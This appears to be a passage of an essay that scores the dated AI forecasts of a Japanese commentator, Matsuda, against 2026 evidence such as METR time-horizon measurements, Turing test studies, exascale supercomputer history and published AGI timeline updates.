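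In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses a forecast that others can score. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and describes their ability by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her software forecasts much too conservative. But METR's November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her median. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but it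 is possible only because she gave percentiles.

Readers can check Matsuda's forecasts only by whether each event happened by its date, and a year alone is ambiguous. "AGI in 2029" could mean by 2029 at the latest, or it could give 2029 as the best guess. If AGI arrived in 2027, the forecast would be correct on the first reading but two years off on the second.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead measure the pace of events against their own scenario, *AI 2027*. On their scale, 1 means that events are on schedule and 2 means that they are moving twice as fast. For the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025, they scored the pace at about 0.65, and later at about 0.75. A comparable figure for a single dated claim is the number of years the forecaster allowed divided by the number of years the event took.

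Matsuda's main dated claims stood as follows in December 2026.

| Claim | Made | Due | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Turing test | 2012 | Mid-2020s | Reported from Kurzweil | Met in 2025 in five-minute tests; disputed under stricter rules |
| AI passes the Turing test and becomes conscious | 2014 | About 2029 | Reported from Kurzweil | Test met early in its short form; no agreed way to check consciousness |
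| Assistant like Samantha in *Her* | 2014 | About 2029 | Own | Largely met, several years early |
| AGI | 2015 | 2029 | Apparently adopted from Kurzweil | Open; 2029 now looks reasonable or even late |
| Exascale computer from Saito | 2015 | 2020 | Reported from Saito | Missed; an American machine got there in 2022 |
| Computer with as many cores as the brain has neurons | 2015–17 | 2020–25 | Adopted from Saito, as part of the fast scenario | Missed |
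| Singularity starting in Japan | 2015 | 2020s | Own, as a possibility | Open until the end of 2029; Japan an unlikely place for it |
| Japan loses the AI race if nothing changes | 2015 | None given | Own | Japan far behind by 2024 |
| Singularity | 2014–15 | 2045 | Reported, then apparently adopted from Kurzweil | Open |
| People stop dying of natural causes | 2017 | 2045 | Adopted from Kurzweil | Open |

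### The Turing test

The best-known evidence that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of its 254 games. Random guessing would give 50%. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% of its games with the same persona. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check that interrogators weren't just guessing, won 23%.

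By this standard, the mid-2020s date that Matsuda reported in 2012 was right, and the 2029 date was about four years too late. The event came 11 years after his 2014 paper rather than 15, so progress was about 1.4 times as fast as forecast.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that studies reporting a pass have not followed Turing's instructions precisely. When they tried to follow the instructions precisely, only one participant mistook the language model for a person. This may be because of the stricter rules or because they tested GPT-4, an older model. Without a persona, GPT-4o won only 21% of its games in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and GPT-4.5 won only 36%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in a three-party test that 36 people completed in May 2026. The sample is small, but the result suggests that models can pass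 in languages other than English. The test in Kurzweil's bet is harder to pass than a five-minute one because its rules call for two-hour interviews.

Passing the Turing test is also weaker evidence of intelligence than Matsuda's early readers might have expected. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, and the successful persona included an instruction not to show wide knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is only one part of this. According to Dentsu-ho's report of his 2015 talk, Matsuda expected AGI to have human-level intelligence as well as pass the test, so GPT-4.5's result meets only the easier of these two criteria.

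### An assistant like Samantha

Matsuda's own forecast about *Her* has done well. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a natural conversational voice in 2024, and Sam Altman posted the single word "her" at the launch. The Ministry of Finance slides, which the AI researcher Shota Imai presented in June 2025, describe systems that can speak in a particular person's voice after hearing a few seconds of it. They also describe agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out instructions by operating a computer's browser and office software. Talking freely and handling the user's affairs is most of what Samantha does at the start of the film.

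The comparison with Samantha is weakest in the assistant's relationship with its user. Samantha gets to know one man over months, whereas an assistant built on a language model can carry over what it learns about its user only through notes of earlier conversations, which the software feeds back to the model. That may be enough, since Matsuda required only that the assistant behave as though it were conscious. Jones and Bergen think such systems could stand in for friends and even romantic partners, but the participants in their study talked to strangers for five minutes.

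Whether Matsuda's forecast was fully correct depends on what he meant by his awkward phrase about fifteen years. If he meant "within fifteen years", he was right, and the assistant arrived before his deadline. If he meant that such an assistant would become feasible only from about 2029, he was too cautious.

### Saito's computers

The hardware forecasts failed. TOP500 (2022), the world ranking of supercomputers, named Frontier the first true exascale machine in June 2022, with a measured speed of 1.102 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Frontier, which uses AMD processors and is housed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, came two years after the date Saito had hoped for in 2015 and four years after his revised date of 2018. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), it took first place from Fugaku, a machine in Kobe, also not built by Saito, that had led the ranking for two years.

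Before his plans collapsed, Saito got Gyoukou running, a supercomputer that used PEZY's chips and ranked fourth in the world in November 2017. The next month, the authorities arrested Saito and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki. Feldman (2017) reports in *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud* that Saito was accused of defrauding the government of 431 million yen, about $3.8 million. In April 2018, Gyoukou left the Japanese marine research agency that had housed it. That July, the Tokyo District Court gave Suzuki a suspended three-year prison sentence for fraud involving about 653 million yen in subsidies for the company's supercomputer project. The court concluded that Suzuki had colluded with Saito, who was still on trial (The Japan Times, 2018).

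The timetable in the failed forecast was already in trouble before the scandal. Gyoukou ran at about 19 petaflops, so Saito needed a fiftyfold improvement in about a year to reach exascale speed by his 2018 date. The brain-scale machine in Matsuda's slides was much further off, since it needed 5,000 times as many cores as Gyoukou, which had about 20 million. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ computations per second for one brain, Frontier has the raw power of about 110 brains, while Matsuda's lower rating for the machine due by 2025 was ten million.

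### A singularity from Japan

Three years of the 2020s remain, and some prominent people think the singularity has already begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, quotes Altman and Elon Musk as saying that we are in it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are in its "foothills". They use the word more loosely than Matsuda, who defined the singularity by machines that exceed all humans combined. Axios uses it for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. Even that process is incomplete, because people still choose the research goals and check the results.

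If a singularity comes by 2029, it will probably not come from Japan. Imai writes that Japan hadn't even reached the starting line in generative AI between 2022 and 2024. He puts the gap in graphics processors at nearly a hundredfold and compares it to fighting warplanes with bamboo spears. The evidence up to 2024 supports Matsuda's 2015 warning of certain defeat.

Imai is more hopeful about what comes next. He argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek, by releasing a leading model built at low cost, has made it possible for Japanese developers to compete. He also points to Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose AI Scientist system carries out most steps of a research project, from proposing the idea to writing the paper. The system is close to the kind of Japanese contribution Matsuda wanted, although it came from a company of former Google researchers and builds on language models.

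The warning is still hard to score, since it had no deadline and applied only if nothing changed. Matsuda had also suggested the opposite outcome, so either a win or a loss for Japan would fit something he had said. That was reasonable in a speech meant to rouse people to action, but it leaves very little that could prove him wrong.

### AGI in 2029

It is too early to judge this forecast, but predicting that year looks far less bold now than it did in 2015. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, their horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working month by about September 2027 and to a working year of 2,000 hours by the autumn of 2028. In June 2025, Imai used METR's earlier doubling time of seven months and expected AI to manage month-long tasks between about 2028 and 2031.

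The trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by only about four months.

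It is much less clear that completing long software tasks amounts to AGI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's tests of models on work that calls for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct ones. A computer can't check in the same way whether a research direction is good. This gap between checkable work and work that calls for judgment matters a great deal by Matsuda's 2017 standard, which was about range.

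In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the benchmarks exaggerate what models can do even in ordinary research work. He compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated time horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If the gap stayed that size, it would delay the working-year milestone by about a year and a half at METR's pace, from the autumn of 2028 to the spring of 2030. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

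Other forecasters expect AGI well before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also consider a higher bar than AGI, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, and give a 35–65% chance that it will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

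That estimate surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026, and they haven't determined what was wrong with that model. They also published the estimate quickly and warn of possible errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading is another reason for caution, since it found that events in 2025 ran slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. But even if they are wrong by two years, AGI would still arrive by 2029.

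All this makes 2029 look like a much better forecast than 2040 to 2050, the median in the poll Matsuda showed his audience. AGI before 2030 would mean that Matsuda's default date was a better guide than the experts' median, but it would not quite refute the poll, because the experts gave that outcome a 10% chance.

### Other forecasters in Japan

Imai's slides list a few forecasts that proved too late. One came from his mentor, whom he calls only "M" and describes as Japan's leading figure in AI. This is presumably Yutaka Matsuo, in whose laboratory Imai took his doctorate. M expected machines to understand language by about 2025, and in Imai's view ChatGPT nearly achieved this in 2022. Imai also lists forecasts of his own. In August 2024 he gave a Japanese education ministry panel three predictions for the next five years, and he considers two of them nearly fulfilled within about a month.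 One was AI with the white-collar abilities of someone with a doctorate, which he says OpenAI's o1 model nearly achieved. The other was the automation of most research that can be done on a computer, which he says the AI Scientist nearly achieved.

Imai draws a rule of thumb from cases like these, which is that if an AI researcher says ten years, expect three. He makes an exception for robots that move like people. The rule fails badly for Matsuda. In 2015, his date of 2029 for AGI was 14 years away, so the rule would have put AGI at about 2019. It also fails for Saito, who expected an exascale machine four years too early in 2017 and a society with limitless productivity by 2025. Imai chose only examples in which the forecast date was too late, and he is generous in judging what has been achieved. Two years after he counted research as largely automated, people were still setting the goals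 and checking the results.

Japanese AI researchers who knew the technology well were too cautious about language. Matsuda was an outsider relying on Kurzweil, but his date for the Turing test held up better than their forecasts. He was too optimistic about computers, where he relied on a Japanese insider with a strong record. The economist Tomohiro Inoue, who sat on the 2017 panel with Matsuda, expected general AI around 2030, and his forecast looks likely to be about as accurate as Matsuda's.

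### Who deserves the credit, and for which date

If AGI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil should get most of the credit for the date, because he published it first and argued for it. Matsuda gave no reasons of his own for 2029. He can claim some credit for keeping it as his default when he knew the experts' median forecast was later, because picking the better of two forecasts takes judgment. But this is a single choice, and an enthusiast for the singularity would probably have made it whatever the evidence.

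Naming several dates also makes it more likely that one of them will be close to correct. This is a serious problem for Matsuda's singularity forecasts, which gave both the 2020s and 2045. If coming within five years of either counts as success, a singularity between 2015 and 2050 would count as a miss only if it came between 2035 and 2039. It is much less of a problem for his AGI forecasts, because he named only 2029 and implied 2030 through his fifteen-year research schedule.

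A fairer method is to judge Matsuda by how likely he considered each date. He treated 2045 as the default and the 2020s as a possibility. If the singularity came in 2029, his main forecast would be 16 years too late, but he would deserve some credit for saying it could happen in the 2020s. He would deserve much more credit if he had given that decade a 40% chance than if he had given it 5%, but he never gave a figure.
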